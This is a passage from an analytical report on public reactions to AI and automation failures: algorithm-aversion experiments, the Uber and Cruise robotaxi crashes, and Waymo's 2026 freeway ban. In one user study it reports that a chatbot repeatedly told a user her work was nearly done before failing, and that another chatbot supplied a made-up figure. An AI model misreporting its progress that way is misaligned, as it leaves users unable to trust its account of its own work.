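This is about twice the number of deaths usually attributed to the evacuation. The scaling is crude, however, because winters, housing and heating methods differ between big cities and the rest of Japan. The count for the 21 cities alone is smaller than the evacuation toll.

In 2011 the government also urged everyone to save electricity, and world fuel prices were high. Comparing regions removes influences that affected all of them equally, but not a conservation campaign that was stronger where shortages were worse. Some people may have turned down their heating because officials asked them to, so price may have been only part of the reason. Any resulting deaths would still be a consequence of the shutdown if the loss of the reactors made the campaign necessary.

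The Japanese estimate also covers only part of the harm, because it leaves out air pollution from the coal and gas plants that replaced the reactors. The deaths it does count came from people going without electricity they would otherwise have used, a kind of harm the earlier formula doesn't include.

### Reopening a closed plant

Closing reactors is harder to reverse than choosing to drive instead of fly. A traveler can fly on the next trip, but a country needs permits, staff, fuel and political agreement before it can restart its reactors, and people bear the added harm every year until then.

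Japan left many of its reactors intact and restarted the first under new safety rules in August 2015, but progress since then has been slow. In 2026, a reactor restarted at Kashiwazaki-Kariwa, the world's largest nuclear plant, bringing the total to 15, according to *Mapa de las centrales nucleares de Japón en 2026* (2026). In September, Ziegler (2026) reported in *Japans Atomkraftpläne geraten nach neuen Problemen ins Stocken* that a data scandal and delays at several reactors were holding up plans for more. Spent fuel is another obstacle. Yamaguchi (2026) reports in *Reactor reboot at world's largest nuclear plant highlights flaws in Japan's radioactive waste plans* that Kashiwazaki-Kariwa is one of three plants whose cooling pools will be full within five years, and that Japan has no workable plan for permanent disposal.

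Germany has gone further and is dismantling its reactors. In June 2026, a group of former plant managers wrote to the government that restarting the recently closed ones was technically possible. They relied on a report by the Radiant Energy Group and a pro-nuclear association, which concluded that up to 14 reactors could be modernized. These supporters acknowledged that Germany would first have to stop the dismantling, amend its nuclear law and simplify the process for new permits, and that the plants' operators had no interest in restarting them under present conditions.

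The report assumes that dismantling stops and preparations begin in January 2027. It says a restart would remain possible for several years after that, but urges a quick decision because further dismantling would damage the plants.

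## Experiments on how people respond to a machine's mistakes

Someone who sees an AI system make a mistake can often stop using it, whereas electricity customers can't choose which reactors run. But they might also stop listening to a human adviser who made the same mistake. To test whether people give up on machines more readily than on other people, psychologists run experiments in which they randomly choose which participants see the errors. Most of these experiments record opinions, or choices worth a few dollars at most. They can help explain why people turn away from a machine, but they are much weaker evidence of how many would do so when their safety or livelihood was at stake.

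### Betting on a model or on yourself

The best-known experiments are in *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015), which gave the phenomenon its name. In the first, 361 participants acted as a business school's admissions officer. They used details from past students' applications, such as test scores and interview quality, to predict each student's percentile rank among classmates. A statistical model made the same predictions from the same details.

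The researchers randomly assigned participants to four groups. One group saw the model's predictions for 15 students, followed by each student's true rank. Another made its own predictions for 15 students and saw how far off they were. A third did both, and a control group did neither. Everyone then chose whether to be paid for the model's predictions or their own on ten more students, earning $1 for each prediction within five percentiles of the true rank.

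A later experiment with 1,036 people used a different task, ranking US states by their number of airline passengers, and a single bet worth up to $1. Two reanalyses of the original data, *An example data analysis* and *Reproducing the original findings*, give the number of people in each group who bet on the model:

| What participants saw before choosing | Business students | Airline passengers |
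|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 59 of 91 (65%) | 145 of 267 (54%) |
| Their own predictions | 57 of 90 (63%) | 157 of 261 (60%) |
| The model's predictions | 23 of 90 (26%) | 111 of 253 (44%) |
| Both | 21 of 90 (23%) | 106 of 255 (42%) |

In the first experiment, 64% of people who had not seen the model's results were willing to bet on it, compared with 24% of those who had. In the second, the shares were 57% and 43%. Seeing their own errors had no such effect on people, even though those errors were larger than the model's, by 15% to 29% in the business school task and by nearly 100% in the airline task. Across all the experiments, 83% of the people who saw both sets of predictions saw the model do better, and even they bet on it less often than people who had never seen it perform.

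In another experiment, participants chose between the model's predictions and a stranger's. Seeing the model's results still made them less likely to choose it, so wounded pride doesn't explain the result. But they bet on the model more often than people in the first experiment, who had chosen between the model and their own predictions, so confidence in one's own judgment probably matters too.

High expectations partly explain how people react to a model's mistakes. In the airline experiment, the control group thought the model would rank 30 of the 50 states exactly right, but it averaged 6. People who had seen its results estimated about 15. They expected to get only about 9 right themselves, yet most still chose their own predictions. Dietvorst and colleagues conclude that people lose confidence in a model faster than in a person who makes the same mistake.

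In the earlier formula, the diversion share for these experiments is 100%, since anyone who rejected the model had to rely on a worse forecaster. But the harm was tiny. In the first experiment, the model's predictions would have earned $1.78 on average and the participants' own $1.38. Seeing the model's results made 40% of people switch, which cost them 40 cents each, or about 16 cents averaged over all participants.

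Participants in these experiments also saw the model miss repeatedly, which is unlike a typical AI incident. Earnings of $1.78 out of a possible $10 mean that the model's predictions came within five percentiles of the correct answer less than a fifth of the time. A robotaxi passenger usually has many uneventful rides before hearing about a crash, and may react quite differently to one rare failure.

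### Blaming one system for another's failure

In 13 preregistered studies with 3,724 participants in total, *Algorithmic Transference* (Longoni, Cian and Kyung, 2023) found that people judge other AI systems by one system's failure more readily than they judge other people by one person's failure. This effect, called algorithmic transference, may make people who lose confidence in one AI system less likely to switch to a better one.

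Participants in one study read a news story, based on a real case in Arkansas, about a woman with cerebral palsy. The state had cut her home care from 56 hours a week to 32 after a faulty recalculation. Half read that an algorithm had made the calculation, and half read that a person had. They then rated how likely another algorithm, or another person, doing the same job in Kentucky was to get benefits wrong. On a scale from 1 to 7, the average was 5.32 for the algorithm and 4.84 for the person. The gap was also about half a point in a nationally representative sample and among people who worked or had trained in technology.

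The researchers draw their explanation from social psychology. People tend to see members of groups they don't belong to as all alike, and few people consider themselves part of a group that includes algorithms. If algorithms all seem alike, people may take one algorithm's failure as evidence about the others.

A study of 502 people supports this. Participants rated algorithms as more similar to one another than they rated people doing the same work (5.60 against 4.46), and this difference statistically accounted for about 70% of the transference. Knowing more about AI did not reduce the effect. An experiment that changed the belief that algorithms are alike provides better evidence. When the researchers told participants that the algorithms had little in common, the transference disappeared.

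The human version of some stories may have exaggerated the effect. In one, a single person was blamed for miscalculating welfare payments across the United Kingdom. Readers who found that implausible or very unusual had little reason to expect a similar mistake from an official in Arkansas.

It can also be reasonable to generalize from one machine to another. Robotaxis in one fleet run the same software, so a fault in one car is good evidence of a fault in the others. Longoni and colleagues point out that government agencies, by contrast, buy their systems from different suppliers or build their own, so the systems are unlikely to be similar. Generalizing becomes a mistake when people extend their distrust to unrelated systems, much as some Filipino parents came to doubt the measles vaccine because of a dengue vaccine.

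Transference matters for reversion because a person who distrusts all AI will turn to a human or go without, rather than try another AI system. Applicants for public benefits may have no human to turn to, since they can choose whether to apply but not who or what processes their claim. Longoni and colleagues conclude that transference may make people less inclined to apply. The studies measured only what people said, and nobody gave up a real benefit, but anyone who didn't apply for this reason would lose money they were entitled to.

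### Mistakes no person would make

AI systems sometimes fail at things that almost any adult can do. Dreyfuss and Raux (2025), in *Human Learning about AI*, argue that people read too much into such failures because they assume that whatever is hard for humans is also hard for AI. It is reasonable to doubt that someone who can't do simple arithmetic can do algebra, but the same inference can be wrong for a chatbot.

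One experiment tested people's expectations of AI with 414 math problems. An early version of ChatGPT solved 82% of them, compared with 67% for the average person, and its success was unrelated to how difficult people found a problem. Yet participants expected it to do worse on problems that people find hard. They lowered their expectations more after learning that it had failed an easy problem than after learning that it had failed a hard one.

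People can also rely on AI too much when they assume that problems hard for humans are also hard for AI. In a second experiment, 117 people decided 60 times whether to give a math problem to a human or an AI system, and saw the result each time. Humans solved 78% of the easy problems and 23% of the hard ones, while the AI solved 66% of both, so the best policy was to give the easy problems to the human and the hard ones to the AI. When the AI had a name and typed out its answers like a chatbot, 34% of participants ended up choosing it for every problem, compared with 15% when the researchers presented it as an impersonal "black box."

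In their field experiment, Dreyfuss and Raux showed 905 current or expecting parents real conversations in which Dewey, a chatbot on a parenting website, had misunderstood a question and given a useless answer. Some parents saw misunderstandings that a person might plausibly have made, and others saw stranger ones. For example, if a parent asks which brand of car seat to buy, advice on where in the car to install it is useless, but less bizarre than a comparison of baby foods.

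Strange and plausible failures both lowered parents' trust, but the drop was 75% larger after strange ones. When the researchers then offered parents a link to either the chatbot or some parenting articles, 39% chose the chatbot after strange failures, compared with 49% after plausible ones. The researchers also tracked later use, which few studies of this kind do, and found that 1.3% of parents used the chatbot after strange failures and 3.3% after plausible ones.

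Those percentages come to about 6 and 15 people, so the effect on real use is uncertain. All the parents had seen the chatbot fail, so the experiment also doesn't show how many stopped using it because of the failure. The parents who chose the articles may have been no worse off, since the articles could have been as good as the chatbot or better.

A newer experiment casts some doubt on the idea that mistakes on easy tasks matter more. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) showed 577 US adults ten attempts by an AI tool to draw diagrams. The tool failed once, three times or five times, on either the simplest diagrams or the most complex ones. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool themselves and earn 50 cents if it drew the right diagram.

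Average bids fell from 27 cents after one error to 24 cents after three and 21 cents after five. Bids did not differ significantly between errors on easy diagrams and errors on hard ones. This may be because participants, unlike the parents who saw a few of Dewey's failures, saw a summary of the tool's error rate before bidding, so they had less need to guess its general ability from the kind of mistake it made.

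These bids don't look like an overreaction. A chance at 50 cents was worth about 45 cents if the tool failed one time in ten and 25 cents if it failed half the time, yet bids fell by only 6 cents in response to that 20-cent drop. However, participants had to write their own instructions for the tool, and may have doubted that they could get a good diagram even when it worked well. The experiment included no human alternative, so it can't show whether people would have been more forgiving of a person.

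### When people prefer the algorithm

Other research has found the opposite of algorithm aversion. Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, found that people often prefer an algorithm's judgment to a human's. The preference appears especially when people estimate a quantity. The researchers also pointed out how much people already rely on algorithms in place of travel agents, headhunters and movie critics.

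This can be reconciled with the betting experiments, because about 60% of the people in them who had not seen the model's results also preferred the model. People may start out favoring an algorithm and lose that preference once they watch it make mistakes. If so, the preference would drop most for systems whose errors users can see, and a system whose errors are hidden could make worse ones without losing users.

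People who reject good advice from AI are not necessarily averse to machines. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) compared 236 US Army cadets at West Point with 702 young people from nine countries who had attended university. Participants had a few seconds to decide whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile. They then received advice, supposedly from either an AI system or a human analyst, and could change their answer. By the paper's count, cadets rejected correct AI advice in 44.4% of the easier trials, and the other participants did so in 45.1%. Cadets followed wrong advice in only 3.9% of trials, and the other participants in 9%.

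The 45% figure probably overstates how often people rejected good advice. The paper describes its count as covering trials in which the AI system contradicted a participant's first answer. But 702 people doing five easier rounds, with AI advice in about 45% of them, would produce roughly 1,580 trials with advice of any kind, close to the paper's count of 1,592. The count therefore seems to include trials in which the AI system confirmed an answer that was already correct, and keeping a correct answer is not aversion.

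Participants also treated human advice much as they treated AI advice. Members of the public changed their answers in 12.1% of trials with AI advice and 11.1% with advice from a human analyst. For cadets, the figures were 6.5% and 6.1%. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate distrust of the system from participants' confidence in their own answers. The data from the public date from 2022, when far fewer people had used a chatbot. The main difference between the groups was that cadets were less likely to follow bad advice, perhaps because of their training.

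### Letting people correct the machine

People are more willing to use an imperfect algorithm if they can change its output. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey told participants that a model's predictions of students' math scores were off by 17.5 percentiles on average. Only 32% of participants used the model when they had to accept its predictions unchanged or do without them. 76% used it when they could move each prediction by up to 10 percentiles, and 73% did when they could overrule half of the predictions.

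People who could move each prediction by up to 10 percentiles moved it by fewer than 5 on average, and their final predictions were more accurate than those of people given the all-or-nothing choice. In another experiment, people who could adjust the model did not lose confidence in it after it made mistakes, and they were more willing to keep using it.

A replication, *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency* (2025), again used small stakes and found a smaller effect in the same direction. In it, 73.9% of participants chose the model when they could adjust it, compared with 51.1% when it was fixed. When participants were told how the fixed model worked, 63.9% chose it, but that increase was not statistically significant.

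If this result holds outside the laboratory, people should be slower to abandon tools whose output they can edit. Someone who finds a mistake in a chatbot's draft can fix it and keep the rest, but a robotaxi passenger has no similar way to correct the driving.

### Opinions about AI

Surveys cover far more people than experiments, but they measure attitudes, which can change differently from how much people use AI. For *Reduced AI Acceptance After the Generative AI Boom* (2025), Baumann, Urman and colleagues surveyed about 1,500 people in Switzerland in early 2022 and about as many in summer 2023, after ChatGPT came out. They asked about using AI in several kinds of decisions. The share who found it "not acceptable at all" rose from 23% to 30%, and the share who wanted only humans to decide rose from 18% to 26%.

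Mistakes by AI may have contributed to this change, but the survey can't show it, because respondents had also seen much more news about AI by 2023, including warnings about its future. Lower acceptance also doesn't mean lower use. A person can object to an algorithm deciding on their loan and still ask a chatbot for recipes, and the surveys cited earlier show American chatbot use growing quickly despite widespread worry.

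People might also become more willing to accept AI if they think badly of the alternative. Rafe and Das (2026) tested this in *Community Driving-Safety Deterioration as a Push Factor for Public Endorsement*, using a Pew survey of 5,410 US adults. The survey asked how serious a problem speeding, drunk driving and other dangerous driving habits were in the respondent's area, and whether AI would drive someone better or worse than a person would.

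People who worried more about local drivers rated AI driving slightly higher, after adjusting for their general attitude to AI. But they also tended to be less enthusiastic about AI, which lowered their rating of it as a driver. On a four-point scale, a typical difference in worry about local driving was associated with a rating about 0.04 points higher directly and about 0.03 points lower through general attitudes, so the two effects nearly canceled out.

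This weakens the idea that people will stay with robotaxis because human drivers are dangerous, since even the respondents most aware of bad driving around them were hardly more favorable to self-driving cars. However, the survey asked about driving in general rather than a choice between two ways of getting home, and most respondents had probably never ridden in a robotaxi.

Blame may not predict use either, since someone who blames a robotaxi less than a human driver may still refuse to ride in one. Longoni and colleagues cite research in which people judged harm to a pedestrian more permissible when an automated vehicle caused it than when a human driver did, while Rafe and Das cite work that found stronger moral outrage at harm caused by machines.

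### What people do after real failures

In a widely publicized failure in early 2023, the technology news site CNET had to correct more than half of the articles it had published using an AI tool. *When AI Fails, What's Next?* (2026) recounts that CNET's parent company paused AI-written articles at CNET and other sites. CNET told staff in January that it would stop using the tool, but by February it was reportedly preparing to start again.

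This reversion was imposed, and the fallback was presumably human writers or fewer articles. Many of the AI-written articles needed correcting, so the pause probably reduced the number of errors readers saw. Abandoning an AI system after a failure is sometimes the right response, but experiments in which the algorithm is always the better forecaster exclude that possibility.

Regular chatbot users seem to be very tolerant of errors. *AI usage patterns are shaped by perceived gains in human agency* (Beacock, Xu and colleagues, 2026) followed 51 daily users in the United States, Germany and Singapore in spring 2025 through diaries, interviews and visits to their homes and offices. Even serious errors did not change use much among those who felt that AI had made them more capable.

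One participant, a business owner, asked a chatbot to prepare a presentation for investors. It repeatedly told her the work was nearly done, then failed ten hours before the meeting, and she had to make the presentation herself. She kept using it because she thought it had helped her far more than it had hurt her. A medical student who had received a made-up figure in investment advice was also unmoved, saying his trust couldn't be broken because he "never had it in the first place."

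These people behave differently from the participants who gave up on a statistical model after 15 predictions. The users had a long record of useful results to weigh against each failure, and many could check or repair the chatbot's output. Dietvorst's participants were new to the model and saw only its predictions and how far off they were.

Beacock and colleagues, several of whom work for Google, recruited only people who were using chatbots every day, so the study left out anyone who had quit after a bad experience. The interviews help explain why some users stay after a failure. To learn how many leave and what they do instead, researchers would have to follow a group of users from before the failure.

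## The Uber and Cruise crashes and the withdrawal of their robotaxis

The two crashes that most damaged the early robotaxi business involved Uber and Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. In March 2018, a self-driving test car run by Uber killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. In October 2023, a driverless taxi run by Cruise struck a pedestrian in San Francisco and dragged her along the road. Both companies halted their cars and later gave up on their own robotaxis. Investigators reconstructed the crashes to a fraction of a second. There is much less evidence about what riders did afterward, and researchers do not appear to have tracked any group of riders from before either crash to after it.

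### Tempe, March 2018

A modified Volvo driven by Uber's software hit Elaine Herzberg, 49, at 39 mph as she pushed a bicycle across a wide street, away from any crosswalk, at about 10 p.m. An operator sat behind the wheel to take over if the software made a mistake.

According to the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the car's radar detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact, when the car was about 350 feet away. The software never identified her as a pedestrian. It classified her as a vehicle, then as an unknown object, and later as a bicycle, switching several times. With each change, it discarded its record of her movement, so it kept predicting that she would stay still or travel along the next lane when she was walking into the car's path.

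The software recognized the emergency 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber had programmed it to wait one second before braking, because it worried that false alarms would make the car brake hard. The operator was supposed to step in, but the car did not alert her during that second. After that second, the car could no longer avoid Herzberg within the braking limit Uber had set, and Uber had not designed it to brake hard just to soften a collision. The car sounded an alert and prepared to slow down gradually 0.2 seconds before it hit her.

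The Volvo came with its own emergency braking, but Uber's setup switched this off whenever the self-driving software was on. The two companies thought the systems' radars might interfere with each other and the brakes might receive conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's path, assuming the sensors worked perfectly. Its system avoided her in 17 and cut the impact speed to less than 10 mph in the other three.

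That left the operator, who had spent 34% of the time the car was moving looking down toward her phone. She looked up about a second before the crash. The NTSB named her distraction as the probable cause, and listed Uber's inadequate safety culture, Herzberg's drug-impaired decision to cross there, and Arizona's weak oversight as contributing factors. It found that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its force.

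Uber stopped testing on public roads, resumed on a small scale in Pittsburgh that December, and sold its self-driving unit to another developer, Aurora, in late 2020. Its cars were still experimental and carried an operator, so withdrawing them took few rides away from the public. The fallback was not obviously worse either, since the same Volvo, with a person driving and its emergency braking switched on, would probably have been safer that night. After the crash, Uber also changed its software to keep the record of an object's movement when it reclassified the object, and to brake hard even if a collision was unavoidable. It left Volvo's emergency braking available as well.

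### San Francisco, October 2023

Cruise's taxis had nobody behind the wheel. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) compiles a timeline from two investigations that Cruise commissioned, one by the law firm Quinn Emanuel and one by engineers. Times are in seconds before or after the Cruise car hit the pedestrian.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| −7.9 | A woman enters the crosswalk against the signal. The Cruise car and a human-driven Nissan in the next lane are already moving toward it on a green light. |
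| −5.3 | She leaves the Cruise car's lane. The car has been accelerating the whole time she was in it. |
| −4.7 | She stops in the Nissan's lane because oncoming traffic blocks her way. |
| −2.9 | The Nissan hits her at about 22 mph. |
| −0.8 | She enters the Cruise car's lane, about 21 feet in front of it. |
| −0.25 | The Cruise car's software sends commands to brake and steer. |
| 0 | The car hits her at 18.6 mph, and a front wheel runs over her. |
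| 1.8 | The car stops, then almost immediately starts to pull over with her underneath. |
| 8.8 | The car stops for good, having dragged her about 20 feet. |

The Nissan's driver fled. Cruise stressed that driver's part in the crash, and the Cruise car would not have hit the woman if the Nissan had not hit her first. But the Cruise car could have avoided her by braking as soon as she entered its lane. Many human drivers would not have reacted that fast either, but a careful one might have slowed down earlier on seeing someone stranded in traffic. Although the car's software had predicted paths for the woman and the Nissan that were consistent with a collision, it did not account for that possibility.

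The dragging is harder to excuse. The software mistook the crash for a side impact and began pulling the car out of traffic, although a side camera had the woman's legs in view. The car stopped only because it detected that a wheel was slipping, and it might otherwise have gone on for up to 100 feet. Remote staff connected within five seconds, but the car was already moving again. The engineers Cruise had hired accepted that an attentive human driver would have noticed an impact and not driven on without checking.

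### What Cruise told regulators

More than 100 Cruise employees knew about the dragging by the next morning, according to Quinn Emanuel's report. Cruise representatives met with the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) and the highway patrol that day. The California DMV's *Order of Suspension* (2023) states that the video Cruise showed ended when the car first stopped, and that Cruise did not disclose any later movement. The DMV learned of the dragging from another government agency and received the rest of the footage on October 13.

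Quinn Emanuel's lawyers concluded that Cruise had probably tried to play the whole video but that a poor internet connection had interrupted it. This makes deliberate editing less likely, but it does not excuse the employees' silence, since they could have told the officials in the meeting what had happened.

The DMV suspended Cruise's permits on October 24 on two grounds. It said that the cars were unsafe, because the pullover had put the woman at risk of further injury, and that Cruise had misrepresented safety information, which made it harder for the DMV to judge the cars promptly. The California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), which regulates paid rides, then suspended Cruise's permit to carry passengers, as KQED reported.

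It is unclear whether the DMV would have suspended Cruise if the company had been open about the October crash. In August, after a Cruise car collided with a fire truck and a passenger was hurt, the agency had only asked the company to scale back its operations. A frank account in October might have led to a similar restriction, although dragging a pedestrian was a much more serious failure. Quinn Emanuel blamed the suspension on how Cruise dealt with its regulators, but the firm's task did not include judging whether the cars were safe. Koopman agrees with the firm about Cruise's culture and argues that the technology and operating procedures also needed fundamental changes.

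The suspension applied only in California. Cruise stopped its cars nationwide several days later, according to Brookings' *The evolving safety and policy challenges of self-driving cars* (2024). The technical fault was a good reason to do so, because cars in other states could have failed in the same way. The company had also lost the trust it needed to keep operating while it fixed the problem. It dismissed many of its leaders, cut its workforce by 24%, and by July 2024 had returned only to mapping and supervised testing in Dallas and Phoenix.

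In December 2024, General Motors announced that it would stop funding Cruise's robotaxi work, citing growing competition and the time and money needed to expand. The crash and the incomplete account of it had kept Cruise from carrying passengers for more than a year while Waymo, its main competitor, expanded, but they did not force GM's decision.

Opposition to the cars had also been building before the crash. Nordhoff (2023), in *Understanding and addressing the resistance towards autonomous vehicles (AVs)*, analyzed 325 public comments sent to the CPUC up to August 2023. People complained about erratic stops, blocked emergency vehicles and the lack of a driver to make eye contact with at crossings. Most seemed to have met the cars as pedestrians, cyclists or other road users, and only a few had ridden in one. Much of the pressure to withdraw the service therefore came from people who would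 not lose a ride if it ended. Like both crash victims, they could be hurt by the cars without ever choosing to use them.

### Surveys before and after the crashes

AAA, a federation of US motor clubs, has surveyed the public about self-driving cars since 2016. It asks people whether they would be afraid to ride in a fully self-driving vehicle.

| AAA survey | Afraid to ride | Timing |
|---|---|---|
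| Early 2017 | 78% | A year before the Uber crash |
| December 2017 | 63% | Three months before |
| April 2018 | 73% | A few weeks after |
| January 2019 | 71% | Ten months after |
| 2022 | 55% | The year before the Cruise crash |
| January 2023 | 68% | Nine months before |
| January 2024 | 66% | Three months after |
| 2025 | About 60% | More than a year after |

The first four rows are not comparable with the last four. AAA warns that it changed its method around 2020, and the later surveys count people who are unsure as a separate group.

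*Consumer Trust in Self-Driving Car Technology Has Made a Sudden U-Turn* (Korosec, 2018) reported that fear rose by 10 percentage points around the time of the Uber crash. The increase was unlikely to be due to chance, and most of it remained when AAA ran the survey for *Three in Four Americans Remain Afraid of Fully Self-Driving Vehicles* (2019). But the Uber crash was not the only one in the news, since a Tesla driver died in a crash in California the same month (Insurance Journal, 2018). Fear had also been even higher in early 2017, so part of the rise may have been a return to normal after unusually low fear in December 2017.

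The surveys show no similar rise in fear after the Cruise crash. *AAA Survey Finds Drivers Don't Trust Self-Driving Vehicles* (Hope, 2024) puts the share of drivers afraid of self-driving cars at 68% in 2023 and 66% in 2024. Given the surveys' margins of error, the true change could be anything from a fall of eight points to a rise of four. The large increase, from 55% to 68%, came before the crash. Fear may have jumped in October and faded by January, which a yearly survey would miss. *Fear in Self-Driving Vehicles Persists* (Puma) reports that the share of drivers who said they would trust a self-driving car had risen from 9% to 13% by 2025.

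The AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety's *Trends in U.S. Drivers’ Perceptions and Attitudes Toward Vehicle Automation, 2019–2025* (2026) shows a slower decline in confidence in another series of surveys. Each year, about 2,000 drivers were asked whether they would be "comfortable," "somewhat comfortable" or "not comfortable at all" using various kinds of transport if the vehicle drove itself everywhere. Comfort with self-driving taxis and ride services, private cars and buses fell over the period, but comfort with self-driving trains rose. Publicity about crashes may have contributed, but a seven-year trend can't be attributed to any single crash.

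None of these surveys measures reversion, because hardly any respondents used robotaxis regularly. Even in February 2026, only 5% of US adults said they had ever ridden in a driverless car (Bishop, 2026, *5% of Americans say they’ve ridden in a driverless car*). Among those who had, 40% said they would be extremely or very comfortable riding in one, compared with 5% of everyone else. Riding in the cars may reassure people, or confident people may be more willing to try them. Either way, fear among the general public is a poor guide to what existing riders will do after a crash.

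### What Cruise's riders used instead

Cruise's riders could not choose whether to stay, because the service stopped within a month of the crash. No one appears to have counted where they went. Robotaxi companies report trip data to the CPUC, but the totals don't identify former Cruise riders. A jump in Waymo's San Francisco rides that November would suggest that some people had switched, but it would not show how many others went back to driving, took a bus or stayed home.

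The little evidence about human-driven services is anecdotal. In KQED's *After Cruise's Implosion, What's Next for Robotaxis?*, Joshua Bote, a reporter who covered Cruise, said people in San Francisco were still calling Uber and Lyft. He was describing the city's habits in general, and most residents had presumably never stopped using those services.

Some riders in San Francisco could have switched to Waymo, another robotaxi service already operating there. Cruise's riders in Austin had no such option, because Waymo was still preparing to launch there as of March 2024, according to Axios' *Robotaxi hopefuls work to overcome their rivals' sins*.

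Waymo's growth is good evidence against a lasting retreat from robotaxis as a whole. By March 2024, it was carrying tens of thousands of people a week and had just begun offering rides in Los Angeles. Its cars had driven a little over 7 million miles without a human operator when it published a safety study in 2023, and 200 million by February 2026. California's regulators also did not hold Cruise's failure against Waymo, and the CPUC let Waymo expand in March 2024 over the objections of local officials. Any algorithmic transference from Cruise to Waymo was evidently too weak to stop Waymo from growing, though it could still have slowed that growth.

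### Whether Cruise's cars were safer than human drivers

Before the crash, Cruise had advertised that its cars were safer than human drivers. Its own published comparison found that they had fewer collisions in their first million driverless miles than human ride-service drivers would have had. Independent evidence did not establish the claim. In July 2024, before most of Waymo's record had accumulated, Brookings concluded that the safety advantage of self-driving cars in general was still unproven.

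On deaths, Cruise had not driven nearly far enough for a comparison. Its cars had covered more than 5 million miles by October 2023. At the US average of 1.35 deaths per 100 million miles, human drivers would cause

5 million × 1.35 / 100 million ≈ 0.07 deaths

over that distance, so a record without a death would have meant almost nothing.

Crashes of all kinds are common enough that their rates can be compared sooner. Brookings describes a study of San Francisco in which Waymo's crash rate was slightly lower than that of human-driven Uber cars and considerably lower than Cruise's. The result is tentative because the self-driving cars had covered so few miles, and because a scraped bumper and a dragged pedestrian each count as one crash. But if Cruise's cars did crash more often than Uber's drivers, moving riders to Uber would not have increased the number of crashes, and riders who moved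 to Waymo would have gained the most.

The Cruise case therefore cannot show that the reaction to an AI incident made people less safe. Showing that would require a reliable injury rate for Cruise's cars and some record of how its riders traveled after October 2023.

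## California's 2026 order taking Waymo off freeways

In November 2026, California ordered Waymo off freeways. When the state suspended Cruise in 2023, nobody could say whether its cars were safer than human drivers, but Waymo has driven far enough for researchers to make that comparison. On city streets, Waymo's cars crash much less often than human drivers do. The best independent study covers no freeway driving, however, so it can't show whether the order raised or lowered risk.

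### Two halts in one year

Waymo opened freeway rides to the public in November 2025. On May 18, 2026, several of its cars drove into freeway construction zones. In a post the next day, which Barmann reproduces, a passenger wrote that the car had "blasted through cones" and sped away from the police, and that he had felt helpless. Waymo stopped freeway rides nationwide and recalled 3,871 cars to update their software. It reported the recall to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety agency. Freeway rides began to return in late July.

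A little over three months later, the cars failed again in the two incidents described earlier, at a construction closure on US 101 south of San Francisco on November 5 and near highway patrol cars on Interstate 280 the next day. The DMV's order took effect on November 11 but became public only on November 17, according to *California bans Waymo from freeways after work zone incursions* (Popa, 2026). The order covers driverless testing as well as rides. DMV spokesperson Jonathan Groveman called Waymo's freeway operations an "imminent hazard to public safety" in a statement quoted in KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’: California DMV Restricts Waymo Freeway Operations*.

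Waymo's nationwide pause then stopped freeway rides in the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles County, Phoenix, Miami and Austin, the only five of its 13 operating areas that had them, according to *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026). The public had been able to take these rides for only nine or ten months.

On November 19, the ban and the wider pause were still in force, with no end date. The DMV will lift the ban once Waymo shows that its cars can detect and safely respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards. Waymo is still testing on freeways with specialists behind the wheel, according to *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026).

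### How the Institute counted crashes

In July 2026, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US nonprofit, published *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), a study of robotaxi crashes. The study had to deal with a large difference in reporting between robotaxi companies and human drivers. Companies were required to tell NHTSA about almost any contact, even a car scraping its underside on the way into a parking lot. Human drivers leave about half of all crashes unreported, and about a third of those that injure someone.

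The researchers started with 1,692 federal reports from July 2021 to December 2024. Removing duplicate reports of the same event left 977 incidents. They then dropped incidents that happened off public roads, involved a car under human control or were not really crashes, along with two that lacked a usable description, which left 736.

The three researchers read each crash description and asked whether a reasonable person would have reported the crash to the police if the car had no expensive sensors and no famous name on it. They always counted a crash in which an airbag went off, but one in which somebody complained of pain and then left the scene probably did not count. Two of the three had to agree, and all three discussed the cases that remained in dispute.

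The researchers judged that 159 of the crashes were reportable, or might have been. Waymo's cars were in 89 of these, 64 of which happened with no human driver aboard. Only Waymo publishes its driverless mileage, so the researchers could not calculate a rate for any other company. Waymo had 64 driverless crashes in about 50 million miles, or 1.28 per million miles. Human drivers in the same urban areas had 4.06 police-reported crashes per million miles. Waymo's rate was 68% lower, with a confidence interval from 60% to 75%.

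| City | Waymo's driverless miles (millions) | Waymo's crashes | Waymo's crashes per million miles | Human drivers' crashes per million miles | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 28.2 | 31 | 1.10 | 4.63 | −76% |
| San Francisco | 16.0 | 25 | 1.56 | 2.40 | −35% |
| Los Angeles | 5.2 | 6 | 1.16 | 4.01 | −71% |
| Austin | 0.6 | 2 | 3.60 | 3.48 | +3% |
| All four | 50.0 | 64 | 1.28 | 4.06 | −68% |

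The Austin figure means very little, since it is based on two crashes. San Francisco's smaller reduction is measured against a human crash rate for the whole urban area, including Oakland, while Waymo drove mostly in the city itself. If people crash more often per mile in the city than around it, the comparison understates Waymo's reduction. In Phoenix, the comparison may instead favor Waymo, because Arizona requires drivers to report crashes that cause $300 of damage, compared with $1,000 in California and Texas.

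Waymo also split its miles among the four cities differently from human drivers, but this hardly affects the overall result. Human drivers covering Waymo's mileage in each city would have had about 192 crashes, three times Waymo's 64.

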